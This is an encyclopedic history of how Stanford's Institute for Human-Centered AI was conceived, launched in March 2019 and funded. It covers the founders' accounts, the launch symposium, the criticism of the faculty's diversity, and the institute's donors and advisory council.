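# The Founding of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI)

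## The idea and the planning, 2016 to 2018

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, or Stanford HAI, is a university-wide institute at Stanford University for research, education and policy work on artificial intelligence (AI). It opened on March 18, 2019, with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy as co-directors. The founders use "human-centered AI" to mean AI that people guide according to its effects on people, that extends what workers can do instead of replacing them, and that draws on the study of human intelligence. In May 2026 Stanford merged HAI with a separate initiative, Stanford Data Science, and kept the HAI name. Most accounts of the founding come from Stanford or the founders, who wrote the fullest of them for the launch, after the planning was over.

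### The founders and their field in 2016

Li became known for ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs for training computers to recognize objects. She began it at Princeton in 2007, and her team published the first 3.2 million images in 2009, the year she moved to Stanford. It later reached 15 million images in 22,000 categories, according to Stanford HAI's *Fei-Fei Li* (2023), an interview about her memoir. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the contest that Li's team ran with ImageNet. He used a deep neural network, a program that learns from examples through many layers of simple units, and his result did much to turn the field toward that method. From 2013 to 2018 Li directed the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL), which the computer scientist John McCarthy had founded in 1963. In New America's *AI and the future of work, policy and geopolitics*,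 an interview from after the launch, she recalled that she was the only woman on its faculty for a long time. In 2015 she and her former student Olga Russakovsky started a two-week AI camp for high-school girls, which grew into the nonprofit AI4ALL.

Etchemendy is a philosopher and mathematical logician. He was Stanford's provost from 2000 to 2017, which made him its chief academic and budget officer, second to the president. James Landay, who joined the planning later, works on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. Stanford HAI's *James Landay* (2024), a profile, describes his 1990s program SILK, which let designers sketch a screen layout by hand and then operate the sketch. It also describes UbiFit, a device that tracked exercise and rewarded it with a garden that grew on the owner's phone. Landay came to Stanford in 2014.

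In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat a human master at the board game Go. Li later said in a 2024 interview with Issues, *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, that the match had not changed public life. But Google, Facebook and Microsoft were spending heavily on AI, and they could offer researchers salaries, data and computing power that universities could not match. By March 2018 VentureBeat was reporting that firms like Google and Facebook had locked down much of the field's talent. Li did not think the exodus of students and faculty was necessarily bad, but she worried about a lasting imbalance, since universities train the talent and work for the public good instead of profit. Etchemendy put it more strongly in Times Higher Education's *Stanford aims to keep its brainchild AI on straight and narrow* (2019), saying it would be "an absolute disaster", including for the companies,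 if industry took all the AI talent. He thought Stanford itself had reached a "good steady state" with them. Li herself soon went to work in industry while on leave from Stanford.

### The driveway conversation

The founders, Li and Etchemendy, published their account in Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), an essay that came out the day before the launch. They say HAI began in Li's driveway in the summer of 2016, when Etchemendy was still provost and was buying the house behind hers.

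As provost, John Etchemendy had worked to "draw an arrow from technology to the humanities" by helping humanists take up new methods. Li wanted to add an arrow in the other direction, bringing the humanities and social thinking into technology. Her reason was that nearly all the people building AI came from mathematics, computer science and engineering. Too few philosophers, historians or behavioral scientists had any influence on the technology, and very few of its builders were women or came from underrepresented groups. Li believed that including a wider range of people would also produce better technology. This is a stronger claim than saying it would be fairer, and the essay offers no evidence for it.

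Li and Etchemendy are the only witnesses to this conversation, and they wrote their account almost three years later, for the opening of their institute. Times Higher Education places the conversation at Etchemendy's backyard fence instead, but the founders write that he replaced that fence, and built the gate in their essay's title, only after he had moved in. Both accounts agree on the more important point, that Li made the proposal and Etchemendy took it up.

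### From Google Cloud back to Stanford

In January 2017 Li, the main promoter of the planned institute, went on leave to become chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, which sells computing services to businesses. Planning continued while she worked there. She and Etchemendy write that the scale of corporate investment she saw at Google, and her work with customers from every industry, made her more committed to an institute at Stanford.

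During 2017 she began to discuss the future of AI with Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a neuroscientist and Stanford's new president. To develop the idea she brought in Landay and Christopher Manning, a professor of computer science and linguistics who works on machine learning and language. When Etchemendy stepped down as provost that year, she asked him to direct the undertaking with her. The two of them then recruited four more professors:

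- Russ Altman, from bioengineering and data science
- Susan Athey, an economist of technology at the business school
- Surya Ganguli, from applied physics and neurobiology
- Rob Reich, from political science and philosophy

Three deans encouraged the group: Jennifer Widom in engineering, Debra Satz in humanities and sciences, and Jonathan Levin in business, who has since become Stanford's president. Dozens of other faculty members followed.

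Stanford's launch announcement, *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* by Amy Adams, presents HAI as the first initiative to come out of a long-range planning process. That process began in 2017 with an open invitation to faculty, students and staff to submit ideas, and Adams writes that the collaboration behind HAI "arose out of that process". Li and Etchemendy don't mention the process in their essay. The two accounts can both be true, but they credit different people with the initiative. Since Li was already talking to the president in the year the invitation went out, the planning process looks more like the way an existing proposal won the university's backing than the source of the proposal.

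### The op-ed of March 2018

Li presented the idea to the public in an opinion piece for The New York Times on March 7, 2018. Google, her employer, reprinted it on the company blog as *How to make AI that's good for people*. She did not mention an institute. She worried that enthusiasm for AI was "preventing us from reckoning with its looming effects on society". She argued that human concerns should guide AI because people make it, intend it to behave like people, and are affected by it. She called this approach human-centered AI and gave it three goals.

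Li's first goal was for AI to reflect more of the depth of human intelligence. Her lab's image-captioning program had once described a photograph as a man riding a horse and missed that both were bronze statues. It had also correctly described zebras grazing beneath a rainbow, but had no sense of what a person would enjoy in the scene. Li reasoned that a machine that perceives so little can hardly anticipate what people need, and that programmers would have to work with cognitive scientists, psychologists and even sociologists. She presented this as a return to the field's roots, since the principles of deep learning come from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's research on the visual cortex of cats, and ImageNet grew from WordNet, the cognitive scientist George Miller's attempt to organize the concepts of English.

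Her next goal was "enhancing us, not replacing us". In surgery, software and specialized hardware could keep track of mundane tasks and guard against fatigue and distraction, while the surgeon concentrated on what takes dexterity and judgment. In elder care, sensors could monitor drug dosages and run safety checks, leaving caretakers more time for the people they look after. Machines would take over the repetitive, error-prone and dangerous parts of a job, and people would keep the creative, intellectual and emotional parts for which they are "still best suited". If machines become good at those parts too, this division of labor will no longer protect anyone's job.

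Li conceded some of this herself, writing that no amount of ingenuity would fully remove the threat of job displacement. Her response was the remaining goal, that concern for AI's effect on humans should guide its development at every step. She also raised concerns about bias against underrepresented communities, the conflict between AI's need for data and people's privacy, and the geopolitics of an AI race.

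She said universities should connect computer science with the social sciences and humanities through joint projects, courses and seminars, much like the institute she was planning. She also called on governments to encourage computer science education, especially among girls and racial minorities, and on corporations to match their aggressive investment with ethical AI policies. A week later, at the South by Southwest festival in Texas, she told an audience that AI "doesn't belong to just a few tech giants in Silicon Valley", as VentureBeat reported. She did not propose a law, a tax or any other measure that would change employers' financial incentives in either the op-ed or those remarks.

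Anthony Picciano (2018) objected to that gap on the day of publication in *Fei-Fei Li*, a post on his blog at the City University of New York. He called Li's argument valid and said it would be fine if everybody in the world followed her recommendations, but he did not believe they would. He quoted Joseph Aoun, the president of Northeastern University, from the book *Robot-Proof*: "If technology can replace human beings on the job, it will." Aoun added that stopping business owners from adopting labor-saving technology would require changing the basic incentives of the market economy. Picciano concluded that some people can take a humanistic approach, but that nobody can monitor and control what happens across international free markets.

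The argument applies even to well-meaning employers, because an employer who would like to keep her staff still faces competitors who cut theirs. Li's best reply addresses Aoun's "if". Researchers have some say over what technology can do, and if the most useful tools need a surgeon or a nurse beside them, employers will buy those. That reply has limits, because other laboratories can build tools that replace workers. And when a sensor saves a caretaker an hour, her employer can give her more time with patients or hire fewer caretakers, however the sensor is designed.

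The founders later conceded much of the point without answering it. Etchemendy told Times Higher Education in 2019 that HAI would not be able to control every use of AI and could only "nudge in the right direction". He was hopeful that companies would not put profit ahead of human well-being, and cited the sincerity of people he had met at Microsoft. But Aoun's argument does not depend on whether such people are sincere. In the Issues interview, Li said that higher productivity "doesn't automatically translate into shared prosperity" and called this a problem for society as a whole. Asked about policies or incentives, she spoke mainly of education and of public computing resources for researchers, and more briefly of policies to look into AI's harms. The op-ed makes a reasonable case for what a university should study and build, but it offers no mechanism for keeping employers from replacing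 workers.

### Project Maven

Li's appeal to corporations was tested almost at once at Google, where she worked. In the same month as the op-ed, news broke that Google had secretly agreed to supply AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon program to help drone operators recognize what their cameras had filmed. About a dozen employees resigned and thousands signed a petition. At the end of May, reporters published internal emails that Li and others had written in September 2017.

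The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes her calling the subject "red meat to the media". She feared press stories about Google secretly building AI weapons. She wrote that she and Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, had been talking about "Humanistic AI for enterprise", and that she would be "super careful to protect these very positive images". In the passages The Intercept printed, she worried about Google's reputation and did not object to the work itself.

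Li told The New York Times that she believed in human-centered AI that benefits people, and that it was "deeply against my principles" to work on any project she thought would weaponize AI. In the WIRED profile *Fei-Fei Li's Quest to Make AI Better for Humanity*, Hempel (2018) reported that Li had no direct part in the deal and had thought the technology "fairly innocuous" before the outcry. That would explain how she could write the emails while holding this principle, though it also means she had not foreseen the objection.

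Google decided not to renew the contract, and Li helped write the AI principles the company published that June. These were roughly the ethical policies she had asked corporations to adopt in March. Google adopted them under pressure from its staff, which fits Picciano's view of what makes companies act. That pressure has not lasted. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, found that employees seemed to have limited leverage over a new Pentagon AI contract.

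When Li returned to Stanford that fall, some observers attributed the move to Maven. She said that her two-year leave was ending and that she did not want to give up her academic post. The timing supports her explanation, since by the founders' account she had asked Etchemendy to direct the new venture with her in 2017, before the Maven contract became public.

### Three wordings of the principles

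On October 18, 2018, Li and Etchemendy announced an initiative "to create an institute" in Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018). Synced's *Fei-Fei Li Named Co-Director of Stanford's New Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018) reported that 25 research projects already had funding at launch and that a second call for proposals was under way. The projects included an autism therapy on Google Glass, a study of gender and ethnic bias in algorithms, and one titled "Adversarial Examples for Humans?" HAI's website grouped them under "Design and Create", "Guide and Study" and "Develop AI", which match the goals of the op-ed.

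The founders restated those goals in the October announcement and again in the March 2019 essay, as HAI's three principles. The table paraphrases each version and gives its place in the order.

| Idea | Op-ed, March 2018 | Announcement, October 2018 | Founding essay, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on people | 3rd: concern for the effect on humans guides each step | 2nd: ongoing study of the impact on society goes along with development and guides it | 1st, "Human": study and forecast the human impact, and guide development by it |
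| Augmentation | 2nd: AI enhances people and does not replace them | 3rd: AI's ultimate purpose is to enhance "our humanity", not to diminish or replace it | 2nd, "Augment": applications augment human capabilities and do not replace humans |
| Intelligence | 1st: AI reflects more of the depth of human intelligence | 1st: AI takes in more of the versatility, nuance and depth of the human intellect | 3rd, "Intelligence": AI becomes as subtle and nuanced as human intelligence |

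The three principles barely changed in substance, but they were reordered, and by 2019 their initials spelled HAI, which may fully explain the new order. Still, the op-ed began with a computer scientist's complaint about shallow machines, whereas the program that grew out of it began with the effects on people. The wording of that principle also became stronger, changing from "concern" in the op-ed to a duty to study and forecast, which a university can hire people to do. The augmentation principle became more abstract in October, when the thing to protect was "our humanity", but the March version returned to capabilities and humans.

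In the New America interview, Li described augmentation as an effort "to change a verb for AI". She asked her interviewer, Anne-Marie Slaughter, what the public expected AI to do to people, and Slaughter answered "displacing". Li wanted the verb to be "augment" or "enhance". She also said the intelligence principle belonged with the others because the AI of the time was too narrow to work well beside people, and needed more sense of context and more empathy before the other two aims were possible. The principles conflict somewhat here, because a machine that understood a patient's condition as well as a nurse does would be better at both assisting the nurse and replacing her. Li partly addressed this by saying that machines need not mimic people and should do what they do best, which again leaves whoever deploys them to choose between assisting people and replacing them.

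Li and Etchemendy described harms from AI in both Stanford texts. In October they wrote about millions of people facing job insecurity, AI-generated content that makes it harder to tell fact from fiction, and biased systems that amplify prejudice and inequality. In March they returned to income inequality, bias against women and people of color, and hopes in the industry of replacing human workers, and added privacy violations and the release of products without proper safety tests.

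Neither text discusses the possibility that humans could lose control of AI systems. The October announcement does contain the sentence "We can't control something so diffuse", but this refers to the spread of the technology across the world, which the announcement describes as something people could guide but not contain. Other remarks suggest that the omission reflected the founders' views. Etchemendy told Times Higher Education that fears about artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with the full range of human abilities, did not seem realistic, and that biased software in parole decisions deserved far more attention. Li told New America that around 2014 she saw two crises, the media's talk of Terminators and the lack of diversity among the people building AI, and that she lived with the second one daily. She linked them by saying that a machine's values come from its makers.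 Her argument concerns who should build AI and does not address the case in which well-meaning builders fail to get the behavior they intended.

### When HAI began and who founded it

The start of work on the institute is best dated to early 2017. The date comes from Li herself. When Slaughter said that Li had founded the institute in 2016, Li corrected her, saying that the groundwork began in early 2017 and the institute opened in the spring of 2019. The driveway conversation came earlier, but it was only a conversation. The popular account wrongly starts with the op-ed. Hinchliffe and Abrams (2023), in a newsletter for Fortune, called Li's work to make technology more human "a crusade she launched" with that article. The op-ed was the first broad public statement of the idea, but Li had been planning for about a year by then.

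The number of people named as HAI's founders has grown. In the 2019 texts, Li and Etchemendy are the leading pair, and Adams lists Landay and Manning among six associate directors. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026) names four founders: Li, Etchemendy, Manning and Landay. Landay was taking charge of the merged institute at the time, and in Stanford University's *Why Stanford is restructuring for AI's next era* (2026) he spoke as a founder ("When we founded HAI in 2019"). The Stanford Daily's *At five years old, Institute for Human-Centered AI looks to the future* (2024) had already called him a co-founder, as had an older Stanford University biography from when he was HAI's vice-director.

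The founders' 2019 essay also supports the longer list, since it describes Landay and Manning developing the idea before Etchemendy agreed to co-direct. Landay may also have influenced the name. According to his 2024 profile, he insisted on "human-centered", a term from his own field. Li was still writing "Humanistic AI" in her emails at Google in September 2017, but had changed to "human-centered AI" by March 2018. The timing is consistent with his claim, though the phrase was common and she could have picked it up anywhere.

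## The launch on March 18, 2019 and the criticism that followed

HAI opened on a Monday with a day-long symposium in the Traitel Building of the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford (Stanford HAI, *2019 HAI Symposium*, 2019). More than 900 people heard Li speak, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford’s New Institute Will Unite Humanities and Computer Science* (2019). The fullest account of the sessions is *Stanford's Human-Centered AI Launch Symposium*, published in The Gradient, an online AI magazine. Two of its three writers were at Stanford, one of them in the language-processing group that Manning founded, so it isn't quite an outside view.

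### The program and Li's opening

The printed program, Stanford HAI's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Symposium*, lists one session for each of HAI's three principles: "Intelligence Inspired by Humans", "AI's Human and Societal Impact" and "Augmenting Human Capabilities". The principles appear in their October 2018 wording and order, although Li and Etchemendy had published a reordered version the day before. Each session opened with short talks by Stanford professors, followed by an hour-long panel with outside guests. The moderators all came from business: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, James Manyika of the consulting firm McKinsey, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research.

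Li told the audience that "the creators of AI need to represent humanity". She meant representation by gender, age, ethnicity and cultural background as well as academic discipline. The Stanford Daily's *Bill Gates, Gov. Gavin Newsom speak at unveiling* (2019) quotes her as also wanting people from all seven of Stanford's schools, "especially from the humanities". Within three days, critics were judging HAI by that standard.

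### What machines could not yet do

The first session was about what AI could learn from people. The psychologist Michael Frank argued that infants learn through social interaction, and that a machine could not reach true intelligence by reading text alone. Ganguli described neural networks as very simplified brains that would improve if researchers borrowed more from real brains. The computer scientist Percy Liang argued for using language to teach machines, because it is easier to define a prime number than to show someone millions of numbers and say which are prime.

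The panel paired Jeff Dean of Google and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind with two academics, Manning and the Berkeley psychologist Alison Gopnik. The Gradient described the industry pair as extremely optimistic about AI's potential and the academics as more concerned with its limits. Gopnik, who studies how children learn, said that AI systems, unlike children, had trouble generalizing from small amounts of data. She added that they could not seek out the data they needed to understand a problem, or learn from other people as children do.

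Manning asked the panel what separates humans from chimpanzees, which also see well, have dexterous hands and show many emotions. He answered that it was language, which lets people build institutions and pass on knowledge. Hassabis agreed, but he thought researchers would have to combine deep learning with the logical systems of classical AI before a machine could truly understand language. Since Hassabis also saw a serious limit in deep learning, the reported disagreement was narrower than the seating suggests.

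Several of these claims have held up poorly. Later language models learned mostly from text, without the classical logic that Hassabis expected them to need. AI agents now look up information and run experiments by themselves, though it is still debatable whether this is the "true intelligence" Frank had in mind. Gopnik's point about data has held up better, because the models train on far more text than any child hears, and Manning's emphasis on language seems to have held up best.

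### Bill Gates on health, schools and danger

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, took questions from two graduates of AI4ALL, the program that grew out of Li's summer camp. Amy Jin, a Harvard freshman, had worked on software that tracks surgeons' hands during gallbladder operations to rate their skill. Stephanie Tena-Meza, a high school junior from Salinas, had used AI to measure water quality in the Colorado River.

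The talk became known for Gates's comparison of AI with nuclear technology. When his two interviewers asked him about ethics, he said, "The world hasn't had that many technologies that are both promising and dangerous", and named nuclear energy and nuclear weapons as the other examples. The Stanford Daily reports that he added "so far so good". Stanford HAI's own account, *Bill Gates joins graduates of Stanford AI4ALL in a fireside chat* (2019), leaves out those words, which makes him sound more worried than he was.

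Gates also pointed out that governments had developed nuclear technology almost entirely by themselves, whereas universities and private companies were leading AI, so "the government just doesn't see it in the same way". This difference makes the comparison less comforting. If nuclear technology has gone well so far, government control may be a large part of the reason, and AI did not have that control. Gates returned to the comparison in 2023. *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) quoted him as saying that AI was "not as grim as some people think". By 2026 he was more alarmed. In an essay reported by GeekWire, he warned that the AI industry was crossing its own safety lines, and proposed a tax on AI and robots and a category of jobs reserved for humans.

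At the launch, Gates spoke mostly about health. Researchers had used AI to search genetic data from 23andMe and found that a shortage of selenium might be linked to premature births in Africa. A program to give selenium to 20,000 women would test the idea, with results due in about 18 months. Gates expected selenium to reduce premature births by 15 percent, which he projected would save 80,000 lives a year across Africa. He also credited machine learning with the finding that azithromycin, an antibiotic that costs two cents a dose, could save 100,000 lives if children in some countries took it once a year.

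According to HAI's report, Gates said that AI was already helping to lower rates of premature birth. This claim went beyond the evidence he had. MacSurfer's *Bill Gates says AI should improve education and medicine* presents the selenium result as still a forecast and quotes Gates as saying of the areas where AI had helped society so far, "I won't say there are that many."

He was blunter about schools, saying that computers in classrooms had been worth almost nothing, which at least meant they had not widened the gap between rich and poor schools. He hoped AI could identify what makes a teacher effective, but that would take long-term data on students, and he feared that legitimate privacy concerns would keep anyone from collecting it unless people found creative ways around the conflict. He also found it "troubling" that deep learning systems were mostly opaque.

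Gates said that in his years at Microsoft nobody had recognized how dramatic the social effects of personal computing would be, and that society was only beginning to debate them. Microsoft had good reason to think about those effects and still missed them. HAI, which promised to forecast the effects of AI, faces the same difficulty, although a university institute has more freedom to look for bad news.

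### Gavin Newsom on the "empathy gap"

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, closed the day with a 20-minute speech without notes. He joked that his state was on the cutting edge of the technology of 1973. Stanford HAI's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Looks to Stanford’s New AI Institute* (2019) reports that he then said there was "an empathy gap, dare I say, in technology" and thanked HAI for bringing empathy into the conversation. Axios quoted him using the same phrase when he was still lieutenant governor.

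Newsom said an executive who planned to replace security guards with robots had told him, "No pensions, no workers comp, no complaining." He also quoted the founder of another company, who said its job was not to make fast-food workers more efficient but "to obviate the need for them". Newsom asked what would become of the country's 3.4 million cashiers. He mentioned Imperial County, where trucking, logistics and warehousing made up the second-fastest-growing industry and might be the easiest to automate.

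These employers fit Joseph Aoun's warning. The fast-food founder had considered something like augmentation and rejected it. Newsom's remedy was education. California had added $10 million for skills training at community colleges to its $204 billion budget, about 0.005 percent of the total, and he said this wasn't nearly enough. He praised Singapore for giving tax credits and tuition rebates to citizens who improve their skills, but he said "I don't know" about learning to code at 55 or 60.

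Earlier that afternoon the philosopher Juliana Bidadanure, who directs Stanford's Basic Income Lab, had argued for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a safeguard for people who lose their jobs to AI. Unlike augmentation, a basic income would help workers regardless of what their employers bought, though it would not save anyone's job.

### Who is responsible for biased systems

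Bidadanure spoke in the session on social impact. Two law professors, David Engstrom and Daniel Ho, also spoke there, and said that government agencies owe the public clear reasons for their decisions, which deep learning systems could not provide. The panel that followed had two economists, Athey and Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT, and two critics of the industry, Kate Crawford and Tristan Harris. Crawford had co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University and also worked for Microsoft Research. Harris had been Google's design ethicist before he founded the Center for Humane Technology.

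Athey and Brynjolfsson talked about how society and its infrastructure would have to adapt, and Athey wanted continuing policy research to anticipate what AI would do. Crawford was more concerned with power, and worried that very few companies or countries could build AI at scale. Her research had found that police departments were using prediction software built on records of racially biased and sometimes unlawful policing. Such software learns from the locations of past stops and arrests, so if officers unlawfully singled out a neighborhood, it can send them back there. Crawford said that AI had no review process like the one in social science and no agreed measure of fairness, and she called for accountability and due process.

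Harris said he had found it hard to interest people inside technology companies in these problems. Athey, who had consulted for Microsoft since 2007, agreed and said the reason was that the measures companies use to judge their work necessarily favor the short term. This explanation weakens the hope that ethical companies will regulate themselves more than a complaint about bad people would, because it also applies to companies with good people.

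According to The Gradient's summary, the panelists ended by agreeing that members of the community share a collective responsibility to guide AI. Crawford had already questioned this kind of answer, asking "Who is the 'we' that is responsible?" and which communities it would include. She also doubted that the private sector could regulate itself. A shared duty that no one enforces would have done little to help Harris when he was at Google.

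### "Augmentation" or "collaboration"

On the last panel, Justine Cassell, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, questioned HAI's own term "augmentation." She called it a positive buzzword that often misdescribes what happens between people and AI. The word fits a tool that amplifies what its user can do, but when people deal with AI socially, she said, "collaboration" or even "competition" may be more accurate, because the person and the system often depend on each other.

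Altman, one of HAI's associate directors, had doubts about the word "collaboration". He said it usually implies equality, while designers build AI systems to put human happiness and welfare ahead of the AI. Fernanda Viégas of Google added that getting augmentation right would take insights from design and human-computer interaction.

Cassell and Altman were mostly answering different questions. She described how an interaction works from moment to moment, and he argued about whose interests should come first. A surgeon and a resident collaborate without being equals, so one can accept both her description and his ranking. Altman's objection still has some force as a warning about what the word "collaborator" implies, since people may give a collaborator trust or consideration that they would not give a tool.

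Neither word covers the cashiers Newsom spoke about an hour later, because both describe the relation between an AI system and its user, and the person who loses a job is often someone else. Cassell's third word, "competition", comes closest to the cashiers' position, but it would have been the hardest of the three for HAI to include in a mission statement.

Cassell developed her view that summer in Issues in Science and Technology, where her *Artificial Intelligence for a Social World* argued for machines that work more collaboratively with people. An AI researcher who replied in the same publication's *Future of Artificial Intelligence* took her to mean that autonomy is a distraction, and agreed. HAI continued to use the word "augment". When it later held a conference on "Intelligence Augmentation", Altman told Stanford HAI that to augment meant improving people's capability and "also the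 quality of our life". That definition is broader than the one in the founding texts, but it does not answer Cassell, who had objected to the picture of AI as a tool, not to the goal of helping people.

### The faculty list

Two days before the launch, Slashdot's *Stanford Unveils New AI Institute* (2019) carried a news report that only 18 percent of the institute's faculty were women and about three quarters were white. The faculty's makeup drew wide attention on Thursday, March 21, when Chad Loder, a cybersecurity executive, posted about it on Twitter. In the post, which Packt Hub reproduces, Loder quoted HAI's statement that "the creators and designers of AI must be broadly representative of humanity" and wrote that its website listed 121 faculty members, none of them Black.

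A Gizmodo reporter emailed Stanford that morning. Soon afterwards, Bidadanure, who had spoken on Monday, appeared on the faculty page. An earlier archived copy of the page did not list her, and HAI was still adding her biography while the reporter wrote *Stanford’s New Institute to Ensure AI Is ‘Representative of Humanity’*. The article called this "a weird feat of public relations".

HAI answered the next day. It agreed that "we're not where we should be", but said it was extremely proud of the faculty it had assembled. It was recruiting 20 more professors and funding new research, with diversity as a priority in both, and it pointed to its partnership with AI4ALL. A spokesperson told Quartz, for its article *Stanford’s new AI institute is inadvertently showcasing one of tech’s biggest problems*, that the problem would take years to fix and that women made up 30 percent of HAI's leadership.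 Li and Athey were the only women among the two co-directors and six associate directors, a share of 25 percent, so the spokesperson must have counted other people as well.

HAI responded in part that more students from underrepresented groups need to enter science and engineering. That may explain the shortage in computer science, where, as Quartz noted, fewer than 20 percent of AI professors were women. The argument is less convincing for an institute that had promised to draw on philosophy, law and the arts, because HAI could already have invited more people from those departments.

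Other critics doubted HAI's motives. Kristian Lum, the lead statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Levin (2019), in *‘Bias deep inside the code’*, that the oversight made her worry that HAI's other commitments were "also empty PR spin". Rumman Chowdhury, who led work on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, told Quartz that Silicon Valley had taken up human-centric AI only once the issue began to cost it money. She feared that the new movement would erase the women, especially women of color, who had done the earlier work. Quartz's examples of that work included Black in AI, which Timnit Gebru and Rediet Abebe co-founded.

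On Twitter, Anna Lauren Hoffmann shared a harsher comment that the launch speakers and HAI's staff were "the people who created the problems we face". That is unfair to some of the speakers. Crawford had spent years exposing such problems, and she raised representation from HAI's stage three days before Loder did.

### What the counts can show

Quartz counted more than 100 people who appeared white among the 121, and a majority of men. Gizmodo counted 72 white men among 114 people, or 63 percent. The two counts are hard to reconcile. If 18 percent of the people on Gizmodo's list were women, there were about 21 of them. Adding those women and the seven extra people on Quartz's list to the 72 white men gives about 100, so Quartz's total requires practically all of the women to have been white, which is unlikely. The reporters either judged some of the same faces differently or looked at different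 versions of the page.

Counting by appearance can go wrong because a photograph does not show how people identify themselves and is a poor guide to mixed ancestry or to whether someone is Latino. Loder's count of zero Black professors was especially easy to get wrong, since a single misjudged photograph or missing name could change it. But no plausible number of mistakes would make either list "broadly representative of humanity", and even one or two Black professors out of 121 would hardly have met that standard.

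The list was also incomplete. HAI said then that about 200 professors had agreed to give it some of their time, so perhaps 80 were missing from the page. Bidadanure's absence could easily have been an oversight, and she was on the printed program, so HAI did not invent her connection after the complaint. But HAI added her within hours of a reporter's email, and that timing seems less likely to have been an accident.

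A web page also can't show why the list looked as it did or how much each person on it influenced HAI's work. The list could reflect whom the founders invited, who accepted, or whom Stanford had hired over the previous decades. The count mattered mainly because, by Li's own argument about makers and their values, a narrow faculty is a flaw in the research as well as an embarrassment.

HAI named Ho and Michele Elam as associate directors in *HAI Welcomes New Associate Directors*, dated December 1, 2019. Elam, a professor of English who studies changing ideas of race and gender, was to widen HAI's work with the arts and humanities, particularly on equity. The announcement does not mention the dispute in March.

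## The billion-dollar fundraising goal and the industry backers

When HAI opened, Elizabeth Dwoskin reported in The Washington Post's *Stanford helped pioneer artificial intelligence* that Stanford hoped to raise more than $1 billion for it. IEEE Spectrum also reported a billion-dollar goal. Higher Ed Dive and Fierce Network's *Stanford aims to soften AI's impact with new institute* took the figure from the Post, so they don't independently confirm it. Stanford's launch announcement gives no sum and so doesn't commit the university to a target. In it, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, then Stanford's president, thanks supporters for "foundational funding" but doesn't say who they were or how much they had given.

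### What the money was for

According to Higher Ed Dive, HAI would spend the money on research, academic events, computing power and recruitment. Fierce Network reported that the recruits would include people then working in the private sector. James Manyika, who sat on HAI's advisory council, argued that access to computing would slow the loss of researchers to companies. His argument makes sense for scientists who would rather stay at a university but can't train large models there, but less so for those who leave for the salary. Computing was presumably not the reason HAI's own deputy director, Michael Sellitto, left for the AI company Anthropic in June 2022. He became its head of geopolitics and security, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI 2023 Annual Report* (2023).

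A billion dollars could also have allowed HAI to turn down any company's money. Universities usually invest a large gift as an endowment and spend around 5 percent of it a year. If Stanford had done this with the whole sum, HAI would have had about $50 million a year indefinitely. That is more than its highest reported annual spending through 2025, which was $34.5 million in the 2024–25 academic year, according to Stanford HAI.

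### The comparison with MIT

SiliconANGLE's *Stanford launches ambitious new AI institute co-led by former Google exec* (2019) noted that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had the same target for its new college of computing. MIT was much further along. *MIT Is Investing $1 Billion In New College With Computing, AI Focus* (Shoot, 2018) reported that Stephen Schwarzman, the chief executive of the investment firm Blackstone, had given $350 million, or 35 percent of the target. That report appeared in October 2018, two days before Li and Etchemendy announced their initiative and five months before HAI opened.

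The two universities were also paying for different things. MIT was creating a college with 50 faculty positions, half of them shared with other departments. HAI planned to hire at least 20 people, including 10 junior fellows, and otherwise to draw on professors Stanford already employed. Its $1 billion goal was very large for an institute that would not be a school, compared with Higher Ed Dive's other examples. Georgetown University had started a center on security and emerging technology with a $55 million grant, and the University of Virginia was founding a school of data science with a $120 million donation.

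### Who sat on the advisory council

Adams lists 17 members of the council, with Reid Hoffman as chair. By background they fall into these groups:

- Eight investors: Hoffman (Greylock Partners), Jim Breyer (Breyer Capital), Steve Denning (General Atlantic), Bob King (Peninsula Capital), Heidi Roizen (Threshold Ventures), Neil Shen (Sequoia Capital), Ram Shriram (Sherpalo Ventures) and Jerry Yang (AME Cloud Ventures)
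- Four people from Google or its parent Alphabet and from Microsoft: Jeff Dean and Eric Schmidt, and Eric Horvitz and Kevin Scott
- Five others: John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford; Manyika of McKinsey; Marissa Mayer, the former head of Yahoo; Sam Palmisano, the former head of IBM; and Vishal Sikka of the AI company Vian Systems

The Stanford Review's *The Review Interviews President Emeritus John Hennessy* notes that Hennessy has also chaired Alphabet's board, so Google's connection was closer than the list suggests. The council was well suited to raising money, but it had nobody from a labor union, a consumer group or a government and was a poor way to hear from the cashiers Newsom talked about.

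HAI soon broadened it. Its annual report for 2019–20 lists at least ten new members, including Mary Kay Henry, then president of the Service Employees International Union; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of California's Supreme Court; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Henry's union represented janitors and security guards, so she could speak for some of the workers whom AI might replace. The new members also included Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, and Schwarzman, the MIT donor.

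### The identifiable donors

Several of the investors on the council also gave money. Li and Etchemendy became the "Denning Co-Directors", a title Landay later shared. Steve Denning was also a vice chair of the council. The title shows that the Denning family supported HAI, but not how much they gave.

Hoffman and his wife, Michelle Yee, paid for the Hoffman-Yee grants, HAI's largest research awards. A grant lasts one year and can be extended to three. Stanford HAI chose the first six teams in 2020. According to its annual reports, it awarded about $20.8 million through the program from the 2020–21 academic year to 2024–25, with a peak of $6.1 million in 2023–24 (Stanford HAI's *2024 HAI Annual Report* (2025)). These are the amounts researchers received, and the couple's gift may have been larger or come in installments.

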